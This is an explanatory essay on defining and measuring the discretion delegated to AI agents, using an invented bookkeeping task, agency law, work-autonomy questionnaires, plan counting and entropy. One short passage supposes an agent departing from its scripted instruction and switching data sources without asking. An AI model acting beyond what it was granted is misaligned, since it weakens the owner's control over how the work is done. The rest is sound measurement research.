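# Defining and measuring the discretion delegated to AI agents

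## What delegated discretion is and how a measure of it is tested

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools, such as a web browser or a program that runs code, to take actions towards a goal that someone else has set. People who assign a task to an agent rarely specify every step, so the agent has to decide the rest as it works. Delegated discretion is the set of decisions that the person assigning a task leaves to the agent about how to do it.

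The idea is much older than software. Riedl and Desai (2025), in *AI Agents and the Law*, take an example from agency law, which covers people who act on behalf of others. Someone tells an assistant to send a document by overnight mail and does not name a carrier. The assistant may choose one, because an assistant has "implied authority" to do whatever they reasonably understand the errand to require. If the instruction sets a limit of $100 and a deadline of 10 a.m., the assistant may reasonably choose a $95 courier over a $75 postal service that has recently had problems. An assistant who spends $150 has probably exceeded that authority and may have to pay the extra $50.

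The limits of an AI agent's discretion can be hard to find. Arora, Vogelsang and Sharma (2026), in *Specifying the Delegated-Autonomy Boundary*, complain that development teams bury decisions about what a system may do on its own inside prompts, tool definitions and runtime policies. A measure of discretion would make those decisions visible. A buyer could use it to compare two agents, and a manager could check whether this month's instructions leave more to the agent than last month's.

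### Method, ordering and adaptation

Delegated discretion has three parts. Method discretion is the freedom to choose how to do each step, ordering discretion the freedom to choose their order, and adaptation discretion the freedom to change course in response to new information.

An invented bookkeeping task shows all three. A shop's ledger and its bank statement for March disagree, and an agent must find out why and then correct the ledger. The agent needs three records and can get each in two ways.

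| Record | First method | Second method |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Invoices | Export them from the billing program | Read the PDF copies in a shared folder |
| Bank statement | Download it from the bank's website | Request it through the bank's data connection |
| Ledger | Export it as a spreadsheet | Query the accounting database |

The agent then compares the invoice total with the total deposits on the bank statement. Next, it either checks the ledger line by line against the invoices or searches the bank statement for a transaction with no invoice. If the totals match, the fault is probably in the ledger, so the line-by-line check makes sense. If they differ, the search makes sense.

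The shop's owner could script the task tightly:

> Export the March invoices from the billing program. Next, download the March bank statement from the bank's website. Then export the ledger as a spreadsheet. Compare the invoice total with the total deposits. If they match, check the ledger line by line against the invoices. If they differ, search the bank statement for a transaction with no invoice. Correct the ledger.

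Or the owner could word it loosely:

> Our ledger and our bank statement for March disagree. Use the invoices, the statement and the ledger to find out why, and correct the ledger.

The scripted version specifies the three methods, their order and the response to either result. The agent can still do the work badly, but it has no choices to make. The loose version specifies only the goal and the records. Instructions can easily combine the two approaches. For example, an owner who worries about passwords might require the bank's data connection and leave everything else to the agent.

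This task is artificially simple, with few enough choices to count. Real tasks don't come with a list of choices, so someone first has to decide what counts as a decision, and whether picking a file name matters as much as picking which entry to correct.

Open ordering and open adaptation are a large part of the case for using agents. Arora and colleagues' first criterion for a task that suits an agent is that nobody can reliably fix the number or order of steps beforehand, and the system must revise its plans or recover from exceptions. One of their examples, a system that coordinates hospital discharges, meets this criterion, but they recommend a plain prompted model for automated code review because its steps can largely be listed in advance.

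### What people mean by "autonomy"

Most writing on the subject uses the word "autonomy", which has no agreed meaning, so whether the ledger agent is autonomous depends on the definition.

Under the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, the agent has autonomy whether its instruction is loose or scripted. Article 3(1) defines an AI system as one "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy", which recital 12 explains as "some degree of independence of actions from human involvement" and some capability to operate without human intervention. Under the European Commission's non-binding *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), a system that depends on a person for its inputs still qualifies, provided that nobody manually controls its output or specifies it exactly. Despite the word "levels", the condition works as a low threshold for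 counting as an AI system.

*When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) leads to the opposite answer, again for both instructions. It defines an agent as "autonomous" only if no principal (a person or group on whose behalf the agent acts) retains authority over it. The shop's owner can call the ledger agent off, so the agent is "delegated". A self-driving car is also delegated if its owner sets the destination and can override the trip.

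A third definition comes from the AI company Anthropic (2026), whose January report on how people use its language model Claude defines AI autonomy as the degree to which users delegate decision-making to the model. Under this definition, the loose instruction gives the model more autonomy than the scripted one. This definition is the closest to delegated discretion, though *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment* (2026), a framework for supply chains, warns against equating delegated decision authority with autonomy.

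Definitions of "agent" also differ in whether they describe independence or discretion. In *Defining AI Agents*, Lassiter and Bent (2026) quote OpenAI's definition, "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", which describes independence. They also quote one from Anthropic that is much closer to discretion, in which language models direct their own processes and keep control over how they accomplish tasks. Lassiter and Bent find that some published autonomy levels are based on the agent's task performance, others on the agent's role and others on the user's role.

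Adaptation discretion can also be confused with "adaptiveness" in the AI Act. That term refers to self-learning that changes a system's behaviour during use, so the same input may later produce a different result. Adaptation discretion does not require such learning, so the ledger agent has it if the owner lets the agent choose the next step after it has seen the totals.

### Capability, automation, tools and supervision

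Capability is how well an agent performs a task. An agent with the same skill has no discretion under the scripted ledger instruction and a good deal under the loose one. *How GUI Agents Fail* (2026) offers some evidence that skill and latitude vary separately. It compared agents that operate software through its screens on the same tasks with detailed and with concise instructions, across 1,859 matched pairs. The agents succeeded 639 times with detailed instructions and 655 times with concise ones, a difference too small to be conclusive, but with detailed instructions they covered more of the required path and strayed from it less. Although the totals were close, in 442 pairs the agent succeeded under one wording and failed under the other, and the effects differed between models.

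A task can be highly automated, in the sense of being done without back-and-forth, and still leave an AI agent little discretion. In an example from Anthropic, a user types "Translate this paragraph into French" and takes the result. Claude has little to decide because the paragraph largely determines the translation. Conversely, a couple planning a holiday may trade thirty messages with an agent and still let it pick every hotel.

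An agent can also have many tools and little discretion. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) describes an agent that has many tools but deliberately asks for the user's feedback before it continues, which in the paper's terms means more agency and less autonomy. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, places tools and autonomy in different parts of an agent's software. The scaffold gives the model its tools, while the harness runs the loop of planning, acting and observing, and may contain approval checkpoints that govern how far the agent can decide and act independently. Connecting the ledger agent to the shop's e-mail and payroll would give it more tools but no more discretion, as long as the scripted instruction stayed in place.

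Absence of supervision is the most likely of the four to be mistaken for discretion, because many definitions of autonomy combine the two. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses the word to mean independence from "human direction and oversight", but an agent can be free of one and not the other. In that study, Claude rated close to a million agent actions for autonomy on a scale from 1 to 10. Routine status checks on computer systems averaged 8.0, among the highest scores, and automatic meeting reminders averaged 7.6. Such jobs may run unsupervised, but a reminder with a fixed time and a fixed list of recipients leaves the agent almost nothing to decide. By contrast, the hospital system that Arora and colleagues describe has real choices about the content and wording of the discharge instructions it drafts, but a clinician must approve them.

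### Granted and exercised discretion

Granted discretion is the set of decisions an agent is permitted to make, whether or not it makes them. Exercised discretion is the set of decisions it makes for itself while working. Suppose the ledger agent receives the loose instruction and writes back to ask the owner which method to use for each record. The owner has granted a lot of discretion, and the agent has exercised hardly any of it. An agent can also exercise discretion that nobody granted, for example if the scripted instruction requires a download from the bank's website, the website is down, and the agent switches to the data connection without asking.

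The economists Aghion and Tirole made a similar distinction in 1997 between formal authority, which is the official right to decide, and real authority, which goes to whoever controls information and initiative. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) applies this distinction to AI. A manager may approve every plan and still lose real authority to a system that selects the options and frames the trade-offs. The shop's owner is in that position if the agent must ask before correcting the ledger but presents only one possible correction.

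A written policy records the discretion an agent has been granted, but not how the agent uses it. Arora and colleagues propose a policy that sorts an agent's actions into three tiers: those it may take without review, those it may propose but not carry out until a human approves, and those it may never take, whatever its instructions. Their hospital system may read charts and compare medication lists, may draft instructions for a clinician, and may never sign a discharge order.

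Measuring exercised discretion requires examining the work itself. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) used a model-based classifier, a language model prompted to assign labels, to list the meaningful decisions in each coding session and attribute each one to the user or to Claude. On average, users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, and Claude about 80% of the decisions about how to do it. These percentages measure exercised discretion, but not how many of Claude's decisions the users had meant to leave to it.

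Granted discretion is hard to measure when an instruction leaves something out. The loose ledger instruction, for example, does not specify how to obtain the bank statement. Under agency law, that omission would count as permission, within what the agent can reasonably understand the owner to want. A stricter reader would count only the choices the owner expressly left open, and would score the same instruction much lower. A usable measure needs a rule for such omissions, and its makers should state it.

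They should also state the unit they score, whether a single action, a task, a session of work or a whole system. For example, a rater assessing discretion over the order of steps might look at one tool call, which is a single request by the agent to run a program or query a service. The rater sees the agent download a bank statement but cannot tell whether the agent chose to do that first. Anthropic had this problem in its study of agent autonomy. It scored customers' agents one tool call at a time because it had no reliable way to link separate requests into sessions, so it could not reconstruct how actions combined into longer sequences. The sample also over-represented agents that make many calls in a row.

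Scoring the whole system would give the ledger agent one score for both of the owner's instructions, even though the instructions changed its discretion. Anthropic treats autonomy as a characteristic of a deployment, which the model, the user and the product shape together, rather than a fixed property of a model. The natural unit for delegated discretion is the task together with its instruction, since all three parts are present there. A session may contain several such tasks with very different amounts of latitude, and an average over them may not describe any of them well.

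### Reliability and validity

Reliability is the degree to which a measure gives the same result across different raters or repeated runs. If two people score the loose ledger instruction 4 and 2 on a five-point scale, the measure has a reliability problem. When a language model does the rating, the test is to run it again or use another model. Anthropic noted in its January report that different models can classify the same material differently, though it found the effects modest. Lassiter and Bent use "reliability" to mean the consistency of an agent's own performance over time and repetition, so an agent that is unreliable in their sense can still have a reliable discretion score.

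A measure can be reliable but worthless. The number of words in an instruction is as reliable as a measure can be, and it would often track discretion, because scripts leave little discretion and tend to be long. But adding three paragraphs on the shop's history would change the count without removing any of the agent's choices.

Construct validity is the degree to which a measure captures what its makers intend it to capture. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains that a construct is a theoretical quantity that, unlike a person's height, nobody can measure directly. Discretion is a construct, so researchers have to gather indirect evidence. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), which covers tests for language models, describes several kinds.

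A measure has convergent validity if it agrees with other measures of the same thing. It has discriminant validity if it is distinct from measures of different things, so a discretion score should not simply reproduce a ranking of agents by capability or number of tools. It has predictive validity if it predicts something the construct should affect. For instance, agents with high discretion scores should vary more in how they carry out repeated runs of the same task, because their instructions don't hold them to one route.

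These checks can expose serious errors. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) compared how 56 benchmarks, or standard tests, ranked 53 AI models. Accuracy scores on BBQ, a test for social bias, agreed more closely with scores on reasoning tests than with scores on other bias tests. Companies often report no other bias benchmark for their recent commercial models.

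Desai and colleagues also found that a shared format made some benchmarks agree more closely than others that shared a subject. Several measures of discretion use a language model as the rater, so two scores from the same model might agree because of how that model tends to judge. Disagreement is just as hard to interpret. Desai and colleagues point out that when a concept is vague, a low correlation between two tests may mean that one is faulty or that each captures a legitimate version of the concept. The second explanation is plausible for "autonomy", which is a loose term.

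Researchers still rely heavily on agreement between measures. *Validating LLMs in social science* (2026) reviewed papers that use language models to produce measurements and found that the checks were limited and inconsistent, and mostly tested convergent validity. Researchers reported no validation for eight measurement tasks in six of the papers.

### The known-groups test

A known-groups test checks a measure without comparing it to a second one. Researchers apply the measure to groups that they already know differ in the relevant respect, and see whether the scores differ too. *Measuring Love Toward AI* (2026) uses the test on a questionnaire about love for AI systems, comparing people who have had an AI lover with people who have not. The test fits a causal account of validity from Borsboom and colleagues, summarised in *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025), which requires that the attribute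 exist and that changes in it cause changes in the score.

To test a measure, psychologists usually have to find groups that already differ in what it measures. Someone testing a measure of discretion can instead create the groups by writing instructions that differ only in the latitude they give. The tester keeps the model, tools, records and supervision the same, scores the ledger task under the scripted and the loose instruction, and checks that the score is higher under the loose one.

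The test is more precise when the instruction frees one part of the task at a time. For example, an instruction might fix the methods and the next steps but let the agent collect the records in any order. If the score does not change, the measure does not capture discretion over order. The tester can then keep the instruction the same and use a stronger model, add a few tools, or remove an approval step. None of these changes should affect a measure of granted discretion.

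It is hard to write instructions that differ only in latitude. The scripted ledger instruction also contains information, such as where to find the bank statement and what to do about a mismatch. Similarly, the detailed instructions in *How GUI Agents Fail* may have improved the agents' paths by restricting the agents or by informing them. *Good Benchmarks* (2026), a guide to writing tasks for agents, recommends brief instructions that state the goal and give the agent latitude. A tester who follows it will shorten the instructions and add latitude at the same time, which makes the effects of information and latitude harder to separate.

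A third instruction that lists both methods for each record, explains what a match or a mismatch suggests, and leaves every choice to the agent would help test the measure. It would be as informative as the script and about as open as the loose version. If the measure scores it close to the loose version, it is probably responding to latitude, whereas a score close to the script's probably reflects length or detail.

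Testing a measure of exercised discretion takes more care, because the tester controls what an instruction permits but not what the agent does with it. An agent may consult the owner about every choice even under the loose wording, and the score should then stay the same. The tester has to confirm from the run records that the agent decided more for itself before concluding that the measure is faulty.

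## Questionnaires on freedom at work

Researchers who study jobs were measuring discretion long before anyone delegated work to software, usually by asking the worker. They call it "job autonomy" or "work autonomy". *The Good, the Bad, and the Unknown about Job Autonomy* (Mücke, 2024) traces the modern research to Hackman and Oldham, who in 1976 defined autonomy as the freedom to schedule one's work and choose its procedures. Their questionnaire, the Job Diagnostic Survey, gives a single autonomy score covering both.

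In 1985 James Breaugh, an American management researcher, objected that the usual measures ran separate freedoms together and also confused autonomy with working independently of other people. A night watchman on a fixed round works alone but decides very little. Breaugh wrote a new questionnaire with nine items in three scales:

- **Methods:** for example, whether workers are free to choose the methods they use.
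- **Scheduling:** for example, whether they have some control over the sequence of their activities.
- **Criteria:** for example, whether they can change their objectives, or how their employer evaluates them.

Workers answer each item from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), and the score for a scale is the average of its three items.

The Work Design Questionnaire, which Morgeson and Humphrey published in 2006, covers many features of a job besides autonomy. They tested it on 540 people in 243 jobs. Its nine autonomy items use a five-point scale and also form three groups. The scheduling and methods groups resemble Breaugh's, and one scheduling item asks whether workers can decide the order in which they do things. The third group covers decision-making instead of criteria. Its items ask whether the job lets people use their own initiative or judgement and make many decisions themselves.

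Both questionnaires therefore have items on method discretion and ordering discretion. Breaugh's criteria scale falls outside delegated discretion, because it concerns the goals of the work and how the employer judges it.

### Do the items measure three things or one?

Researchers first check that people's answers to the items within a scale are correlated, usually with Cronbach's alpha, which approaches 1 as the correlations get stronger. For *k* items with an average correlation of *r*, alpha is roughly *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*), so a three-item scale with an alpha of 0.91 has an average correlation of about 0.77.

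*Psychometric Properties of the Work Autonomy Scale in the Brazilian Context* (Silva Louro, Gabardo-Martins and colleagues, 2026) collects Breaugh's results and adds new ones from 718 Brazilian workers. In Breaugh's first two samples, of 97 and 312 American workers, alpha was 0.92 and 0.91 for methods, 0.81 in both for scheduling, and 0.77 and 0.83 for criteria. These figures are good, but the three methods items are close to paraphrases of one another, so people who agree with one can hardly disagree with the others.

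It is harder to establish whether the three scales differ from each other. Researchers test this with factor analysis, which models the correlations among many items as the result of a few hidden variables, or factors. An item's loading is the strength of its link to its factor. The predicted correlation between two items on the same factor is the product of their loadings. If the items belong to different factors, that product is multiplied by the correlation between the factors.

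In the Brazilian data, for example, two methods items have loadings of 0.87 and 0.88, so they should correlate at about 0.77 (0.87 × 0.88). A scheduling item has a loading of 0.74, and the methods and scheduling factors correlate at 0.77, so this item should correlate with the first methods item at only about 0.50 (0.87 × 0.74 × 0.77). If the actual correlations drop this much between scales, the scales are separable.

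Exploratory factor analysis finds groups of questions, called factors, in the data without a proposed grouping, and in Breaugh's first two samples it produced the three expected factors. Confirmatory factor analysis starts from a proposed grouping and measures how far its predictions are from the data. Breaugh ran one in 1989 on 9,421 employees of a multinational company, and three factors fitted well. In Brazil, three factors fitted much better than one, with an error index (RMSEA, where lower is better) of 0.134 against 0.287, but this was still above the researchers' limit of 0.10.

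Silva Louro and colleagues preferred another model, with a general autonomy factor above the three factors, because its error was only 0.070. But the general factor needs three loadings to account for three correlations, so this model is mathematically equivalent to the plain three-factor model and should fit exactly as well. The difference in error must come from the estimation or the reporting, so it is not a reason to prefer the model with the general factor.

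The correlations between the factors are more informative:

| Pair of scales | Breaugh, 1989 | Breaugh, 1999 | Brazil, 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Methods and scheduling | 0.52 | 0.72 | 0.77 |
| Methods and criteria | 0.45 | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| Scheduling and criteria | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.83 |

In the 1989 sample, methods and scheduling shared about 27% of their variance (the square of 0.52), compared with about 59% in Brazil. Translation may explain some of the overlap in Brazil, because the first methods item in the Portuguese version asks whether workers may choose the order of their actions, which mixes method with sequence. The two freedoms also tend to occur together, since an employer who trusts people to choose their methods will probably let them arrange their day. Workers may answer all nine items from one general impression of how free they are.

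*New measures of job control, cognitive demand and production responsibility*, by Jackson, Wall and colleagues, also measures control over timing and control over methods separately, as two of five factors. The same five-factor model fitted two samples of shop-floor employees.

### Checking workers' answers

A questionnaire can have clean factors and still measure how people feel about their jobs more than how much freedom they have. One way to test this is to check workers' answers against other people's ratings of the same jobs. *Further investigation of the work autonomy scales* (Breaugh, 1999) compared the answers of 79 working MBA students with ratings from 35 of their supervisors and 44 of their colleagues. Colleagues' ratings correlated with the workers' own at 0.37 for methods, 0.46 for scheduling and 0.34 for criteria. Supervisors' ratings correlated at 0.17, 0.32 and 0.36, and the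 first was not statistically significant. With only 35 supervisors, the true correlation for methods could lie anywhere from about −0.2 to 0.5. Lower agreement on methods would still make sense if supervisors mostly see the finished work.

The students' scores were fairly consistent when they took the questionnaire again, correlating with their first scores at between 0.73 and 0.76.

The scales also pass simple known-groups tests. Breaugh found that full-time employees reported more autonomy than part-time ones, as predicted. In Brazil, people in leadership positions averaged 4.93 and everyone else 4.18, a difference of half a standard deviation. An experiment gives stronger evidence because the researcher controls how much autonomy people have. In *The experimental effects of autonomy on performance* (1983), people given more autonomy reported having more. They also did less work, and its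 quality did not change.

That result is hard to reconcile with surveys of real jobs. Florida State University's *Working hard or hardly working?*, which summarizes a review of 259 studies and almost 220,000 workers, links autonomy to better performance and higher satisfaction. Mücke notes that autonomy was the only core job characteristic in that review significantly related to objective performance. But it is hard to tell from surveys whether freedom improves performance or good workers are given more freedom. For an AI agent, performance is a poor test of a discretion measure anyway, because discretion and capability differ. Job satisfaction, which correlated at 0.59 with autonomy in Brazil, is not a useful test for a program either.

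Contented workers may also describe their jobs as freer than they are. Spector and Fox (2003), in *Reducing Subjectivity in the Assessment of the Job Environment*, tried to reduce this error by asking for facts. Seven of the ten items in their Factual Autonomy Scale ask how often workers have to ask permission for something, and the other three ask how often certain events happen. Answers run from 1 to 5, and the scorer subtracts each from 6 and adds up the results, so a higher total means more freedom (*Factual Autonomy Scale FAS*). Compared with the autonomy items in the Job Diagnostic Survey, workers' answers to the factual items agreed more closely with supervisors' answers in one study and co-workers' answers in another, and correlated less with job satisfaction.

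The European Working Conditions Survey asks whether people can influence the order of their tasks, their methods and their pace. GESIS's *European Working Conditions Survey (EWCS) (English Version)* reports that in trial interviews for the survey, most people answered "yes" if they could do so even sometimes, and "no" only if they had absolutely no say. A yes-or-no question would therefore miss much of the difference between a little discretion and a lot.

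### Who could answer for an agent?

The items on methods and order need little rewording for AI agents. "I am free to choose my methods" becomes "The instruction leaves the agent free to choose its methods". Agents also allow a better test of whether these kinds of freedom are separable, because an instruction can fix every method but let the agent choose the order of steps, which an employer can rarely do with a whole job.

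Self-report questionnaires transfer badly to AI agents. Workers answer from months of experience in a job, and even their answers agree only moderately with those of the people around them. An agent that has just received a task can read the instruction, but it may not have been told that the software around it will block a website or stop for approval. It may also repeat what its prompt says about it. If a product's hidden instructions describe the model as a "fully autonomous bookkeeper", it could agree strongly with all nine items even while following a script. Cronbach's alpha would not expose the error, because a model can give the same wrong answer to three paraphrases of the same question.

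The user is better placed to say what the instruction was meant to leave open, but often doesn't know what the product permits. The developer knows the permissions and approval steps, but usually hasn't seen the instruction. An outside rater can read the instruction as well as the permissions and approval steps, and several raters can score the same case independently, which makes reliability easy to check. The rater could also be a language model.

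Outside raters are also biased. *People Perceive More Phantom Costs From Autonomous Agents* (2025) describes an experiment that varied whether a human or a robot offered a discount, how large the discount was, and whether the agent was described as autonomous. Participants then rated the agent's autonomy. The description had by far the largest effect, with average ratings of 5.44 for "autonomous" agents and 3.81 for the others. But participants also rated humans above robots (4.92 against 4.34), and agents that gave small discounts above those that gave large ones (4.75 against 4.50), although the size of a discount has no obvious bearing on how free the agent was to set it. Raters of AI agents should probably see the instruction and the permissions but not the result, so that an impressive result does not raise the score.

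Factual questions would help here too, since anyone with the records could count how often an agent asks permission. But an agent with a complete script has nothing to ask about, so the count alone would make it look very free. A rater would also need to know what the agent could have decided differently.

No well-known study has given Breaugh's items or the Work Design Questionnaire to an AI agent. The closest work applies such ideas to people who use or oversee AI. In *Autonomy for Older Adult-Agent Interaction*, An (2025) plans to adapt several scales, including Breaugh's, to ask older people whether they feel in control when they use an agent. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) examines the method autonomy of people who check an AI system's grading. They could choose which student answers to inspect, but they felt less in control because it was unclear which decisions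 were theirs.

Questionnaires that rate machines tend to measure something broader than discretion. The HRI Scale Database's *Perceived Agency (PA) Scale* (2024) has people judge whether an entity acts with purpose, has goals and can create new ones. *Toward RAPS* (2024) begins to develop a scale of how autonomous people perceive a robot to be. These perceptions may depend on how lifelike a machine seems, and an agent can seem purposeful while following a script.

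Questionnaires on AI autonomy have mostly measured how much of it users want. *You Shall Not Pass!* (2026) asked software developers how much autonomy they would accept for different kinds of work, on a five-level scale ordered by who decides and who acts. At the second level, for instance, the AI makes suggestions or flags problems, while the developer decides and does the work. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes a similar effort by Shao and colleagues, whose Human Agency Scale records how much human involvement people want in a task. Their database covers 1,500 workers and 844 tasks. The autonomy people say they want can differ from the discretion they actually grant. For example, a developer who would accept a high level of autonomy in code testing may still write an instruction that dictates every test.

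### Scoring the ledger task

The table below applies Breaugh's nine items to the bookkeeping task, under the scripted and the loose instruction. The scores are invented for illustration.

| Item, reworded for an agent | Scripted | Loose |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Methods** | | |
| May decide how to go about the job | 1 | 7 |
| May choose its procedures | 1 | 7 |
| Is free to choose its methods | 1 | 7 |
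| **Scheduling** | | |
| Controls the schedule of its work | 1 | 4 |
| Has some control over the order of its activities | 1 | 6 |
| Can decide when to do particular activities | 1 | 5 |
| **Criteria** | | |
| Can change how the owner evaluates its work | 1 | 1 |
| Can change its objectives | 1 | 1 |
| Has some control over what it is supposed to accomplish | 1 | 1 |

Under the loose instruction, the agent averages 7 for methods, 5 for scheduling and 1 for criteria. Scheduling scores below 7 because the owner decides when the job starts and the agent must fetch the records before it can compare totals. The overall average of 4.3 suggests moderate freedom, although the owner has left open nearly everything about how to do the job. Without the criteria items, the average is 6. The Work Design Questionnaire has no such items, so the same instruction would score near the top of its scale.

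None of the nine items covers adaptation. If the owner scripts the methods and their order but lets the agent decide what to do after comparing the totals, the agent has real discretion that Breaugh's scores would barely reflect. The decision-making items in the Work Design Questionnaire come closer because they cover initiative and judgement, but they don't separate a choice made at the outset from a change of plan halfway through. Jackson and colleagues measure problem-solving demand, or how much a job requires people to solve problems, but a job can require this and still prescribe the response to every fault. A new item would have to measure directly whether the agent may choose its next step when it finds something the instruction did not cover.

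Raters would also need a rule for scoring partial freedom. If the owner insists on the bank's data connection but leaves the other two methods open, one rater might reasonably score the methods items 5 and another 3, because the items do not specify how much one fixed choice should affect the score.

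## Counting the choices that instructions leave open

One way to measure the partial discretion an instruction grants is to count all the plans it permits.

Under the loose instruction, the agent can collect the three records in 3! = 6 orders. It has two methods for each record, which makes 2³ = 8 combinations of methods. Any order can go with any combination, so there are 6 × 8 = 48 plans.

Each extra choice between two options doubles the number of plans, so the totals quickly become unwieldy. The base-2 logarithm converts them to bits, where one bit is a free choice between two options. Independent choices multiply the number of plans, so their bits add. The 48 plans come to log₂ 48 = 5.58 bits, of which 2.58 come from the order and 3 from the methods.

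The agent can also choose between the line-by-line check and the search of the bank statement, whether the totals match or differ. A complete plan must now specify a response to each outcome, which can be done in 2 × 2 = 4 ways. This multiplies the number of plans by 4 and adds 2 bits. Only one outcome can occur in a given run, so the agent uses at most one of those 2 bits.

| What the instruction leaves open | Plans | Bits |
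| --- | --- | --- |
| Methods, order and next steps | 192 | 7.58 |
| Methods and order | 48 | 5.58 |
| Methods only | 8 | 3 |
| Order only | 6 | 2.58 |
| Next steps only | 4 | 2 |
| Nothing | 1 | 0 |

If the owner requires the bank's data connection and leaves everything else open, 96 plans remain, or 6.58 bits. That is exactly one bit less than if the owner had left the method open too.

The count passes the known-groups test almost by construction, because it falls whenever the owner settles a choice. It does not depend on the length of the instruction or the strength of the model. An instruction that explains both methods for each record but leaves the choice to the agent still permits 192 plans.

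Adding a tool can raise the count even if the owner's wording stays the same. A third way to get the invoices, for example, would raise the loose instruction's total from 192 plans to 288. One solution is to divide the bits an instruction permits by the bits the agent would have if the owner left every choice open. The loose instruction then scores 100% before and after the new tool is added. With the original tools, the version that requires the data connection scores 87%.

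Real tasks have too many plans to list by hand. *Counting and Reasoning with Plans* (2025) comes from automated planning, a field that develops programs to find sequences of actions that reach a goal. Counting plans is a #P-complete problem, a class that computer scientists believe is much harder than checking whether a solution exists. The paper's tool, Planalyst, translates a planning task into a logical formula with exactly one solution per plan, then converts it into a form in which solutions can be counted quickly. It compares well with other planners, especially when there are trillions of plans.

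The paper also describes an analysis that takes less computation. It identifies "facets", which are actions that appear in some plans but not in all of them. Every plan for the ledger task ends with a correction to the ledger, so that step is not a choice. Exporting the invoices from the billing program is a facet, because half the plans use the PDF copies instead. A list of facets would show an owner which decisions are open without giving the total number of plans. Both methods need a formal description of the possible actions and their effects, but people give agents instructions in ordinary language.

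### How much of the freedom an agent uses

The number of permitted plans measures granted discretion. To measure exercised discretion on the same scale, a tester can run the task many times, record the share *p* of runs that follow each plan, and calculate the entropy:

*H* = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*

Suppose the owner leaves only the methods open, so the agent has 8 permitted plans. If it uses them equally often, the entropy is 3 bits. If it uses one plan 90% of the time and the other seven share the rest equally, that plan contributes 0.9 × log₂(1/0.9), or about 0.14 bits, and the other seven contribute 0.1 × log₂ 70, or about 0.61. The total is about 0.75 bits, a quarter of the 3 bits the owner granted. Entropy cannot exceed 3 bits if the agent stays within the permitted plans, and a tester should count any runs outside them separately.

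Estimating entropy well takes many runs. Ten runs can show at most ten different plans, so the estimate cannot exceed log₂ 10 = 3.32 bits, even if the agent uses all 192 of its plans. In the 90% example, there is about a one-in-three chance that all ten runs follow the favourite plan, in which case the tester would report an entropy of zero.

A similar formula can give a very different result when applied to single actions. *Entropy-Based Observability for AI Agent Behavior* (2026) proposes calculating the entropy of the types of action in an agent's logs. The scripted ledger agent has no choices to make, but if each of its six steps is a different type of action, its action entropy is log₂ 6 = 2.58 bits, because it measures how varied the work is. Action entropy is also an ambiguous sign of how well an agent is working, since a high value may indicate useful exploration or instability, according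 to the paper.

Comparing whole sequences of actions across repeated runs comes closer to measuring discretion. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) did this for four models over 8,000 runs, repeating each task with identical inputs. The average number of different sequences per task was 2.3 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 3.2 for Gemini 3 Pro and 4.2 for Llama 3.1 70B. Accuracy was 82–87% on tasks where a model produced at most two sequences and 41–65% where it produced four or more. Some of that gap reflects the difficulty of the tasks. On the hardest tasks, even the consistent cases were mostly wrong (52 of 61).

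Not all of this variation reflects choice. Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so two runs can differ for reasons unrelated to the task. *Causal state binding predicts action control in language agents* (2026) compared an agent whose actions depended on its reasons, its memory and a veto with versions that lacked this structure. Adding randomness to those versions raised the entropy of their actions but did not make the actions depend on reasons, memory and a veto again.

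Entropy can also miss real choices. With randomness turned off, an agent might follow the same plan in every run and score zero, even though it decided for itself which methods to use and in what order.

A better test varies the circumstances and checks whether the agent's choices depend on them. Suppose the ledger totals match in half the runs. One agent checks the ledger after a match and searches the bank statement after a mismatch, while another chooses between the same two steps by coin toss. Both agents take each step half the time, so the entropy of the next step is 1 bit for both. The mutual information between the comparison result and the next step measures how much knowing the result reduces uncertainty about the step. It is 1 bit for the first agent and 0 for the second.

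However, an agent that follows the owner's script would also score 1 bit, because the script makes the next step depend on the result. The mutual information is therefore evidence of exercised discretion only where the instruction let the agent choose how to respond.

### Autonomy as independence from the environment

An older measure of autonomy also uses mutual information. Bertschinger, Olbrich and colleagues (2008), in *Autonomy*, tentatively proposed it for a broad range of systems, including simple simulated organisms. By autonomy they mean that a system determines its own next state, instead of having its environment determine it:

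*A* = *H*(next state, given the environment's history) − *H*(next state, given the environment's history and the system's current state)

The first term is the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows everything that has happened around the system. *Formal approaches to a definition of agents* (2017) discusses a version of it under the name "non-heteronomy", meaning that the environment does not determine the agent. The second term is pure randomness, the uncertainty that remains even once that person also knows the system's current state. Subtracting it deals with the coin-toss problem. A system that picks each new state at random cannot be predicted from its environment, but knowing its current state does not help either, so its autonomy is zero.

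The formula works well when the system cannot influence its environment. If the system fully controls its environment, the environment's history partly reflects the system's own actions, so taking that history into account would hide the system's contribution. In that case, Bertschinger and colleagues recommend the plain mutual information between the system's successive states.

AI agents fall between these extremes. The ledger agent, for example, both changes the ledger and reacts to it, so we cannot tell from observation alone whether the agent or its environment caused a correlation. Bertschinger and colleagues define a causal version for this situation, but it requires knowing how the system and its environment interact.

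Even the causal version is problematic when the system and its environment act jointly. *The Information Theory of Individuality* (2014) gives the example of XOR, a logical function that returns 1 if its two inputs differ and 0 if they are the same. Suppose the system and its environment each hold a random 0 or 1, and XOR sets the system's next state. Neither value alone helps predict that state, but together they determine it. The formula above gives the system 1 bit of autonomy, while the plain mutual information gives it none.

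Albantakis (2021), in *Quantifying the Autonomy of Structurally Diverse Automata*, tested these measures on 97 small simulated agents that had evolved to follow a path. For some agents, the meaning of the turn signals changed from trial to trial, so remembering the current meaning helped. The observational measure, using four steps of sensor history, was close to zero for agents that did not need this memory and about 1 bit for those that did. It hardly varied among agents with the same task, though their internal wiring differed a lot. The causal measure varied considerably, and its correlation with the observational one was 0.70.

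Albantakis suspects that the 1 bit is just the remembered meaning of the signals. Because that meaning came from the environment, a longer history might account for it and reduce the score to zero. With enough history, the measure may capture only random noise inside the system.

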